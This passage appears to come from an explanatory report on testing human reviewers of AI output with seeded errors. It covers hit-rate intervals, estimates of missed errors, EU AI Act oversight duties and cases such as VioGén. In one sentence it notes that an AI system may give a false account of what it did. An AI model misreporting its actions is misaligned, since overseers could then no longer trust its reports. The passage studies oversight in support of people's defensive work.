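For 40 errors caught out of 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The hospital can reasonably conclude that the pharmacist catches well over half of errors like these. It can't tell whether her true rate is 70% or 85%, and it has no basis for promising regulators that she catches 90%. It also can't confidently rank her above a colleague who caught 35, whose interval runs from 56% to 81%. With 250 seeded errors and the same 80% hit rate, her interval would narrow to between 75% and 84%.

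The result also doesn't show how many sound leaflets she would flag. If she also judges 50 sound leaflets and flags 10, her false-alarm rate is 20% and her d′ is about 1.7. At ten minutes a leaflet, judging all 100 takes nearly 17 hours, and specialists need more time to prepare them. A small department may only have time for a test that identifies very weak reviewers.

The hospital can spread out the work of testing reviewers by mixing leaflets with planted errors into the normal queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans. The EDPS recommends this kind of test to keep overseers attentive, partly because it gives them feedback. The software has to remove every test leaflet after the review, or a planted overdose could reach a patient.

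Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. If the pharmacist catches 80% of seeded errors and finds 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real errors, of which she missed 3. Using the interval of 67% to 89% gives roughly 2 to 6 missed errors, and allowing for chance in the 12 she found would widen that range. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones. If she catches only half of the real errors and finds 12, she missed about 12 more.

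That assumption is the method's main weakness. People who invent errors tend to use the kinds they can think of, but the most dangerous real errors may be ones nobody expected. Misbehavior is even harder to imitate, because an AI system may give a false account of what it did. The hospital can partly address this by seeding leaflets with real errors that earlier reviewers missed and patients or doctors later reported. It can also have specialists closely examine a random sample of approved leaflets. If the specialists keep finding a kind of error that reviewers easily catch in seeded leaflets, the seeded versions are probably too obvious.

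How often reviewers agree with the AI is not a substitute for such tests. The EDPS describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could have reached that rate by overriding the system exactly when it was wrong, which would be excellent, or by overriding it at random, which would be dangerous.

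### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for overseers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but leaves them largely free to decide how to organize it.

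Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or requires anyone to measure one. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a list of questions, including whether overseers have had adequate training to recognize the risks. An employer could answer yes by producing a course certificate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) warns that although outsiders can observe whether someone received training, such procedures are "a poor proxy" for effective oversight. Testing whether overseers catch deliberately seeded errors would give stronger evidence of competence.

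The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 may set more detailed expectations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says the standard is meant to put the Act's rules on logging, transparency and oversight into practice. The Commission must also issue guidelines on both articles.

The Act requires two reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage. Deployers of these systems may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Requiring both people to agree reduces false identifications but increases missed ones. Passport officers in the study by White and colleagues accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs and rejected 6% of genuine ones. If two of them judged independently, both would accept 2% of the fraudulent photographs, but at least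 one would reject 12% of the genuine ones. If the two officers tended to miss the same frauds, both would accept more than 2%.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

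The Omnibus also weakened a separate AI literacy duty, which has applied to all AI systems since February 2025. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a specific level. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, in the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so an organization can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer.

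The EDPS's criticism applies to any organization that treats these requirements as a formality, though it is not a legal interpretation. The EDPS rejects the assumptions that operators naturally know what to do, can do it and have the authority to act. It also warns that flawed systems often produce subtle problems that even well-trained people miss, so employers shouldn't use reviewers to justify deploying a poor system.

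Its account of Poland's public employment service shows how oversight can fail even if reviewers recognize the errors. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially override its decisions, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.
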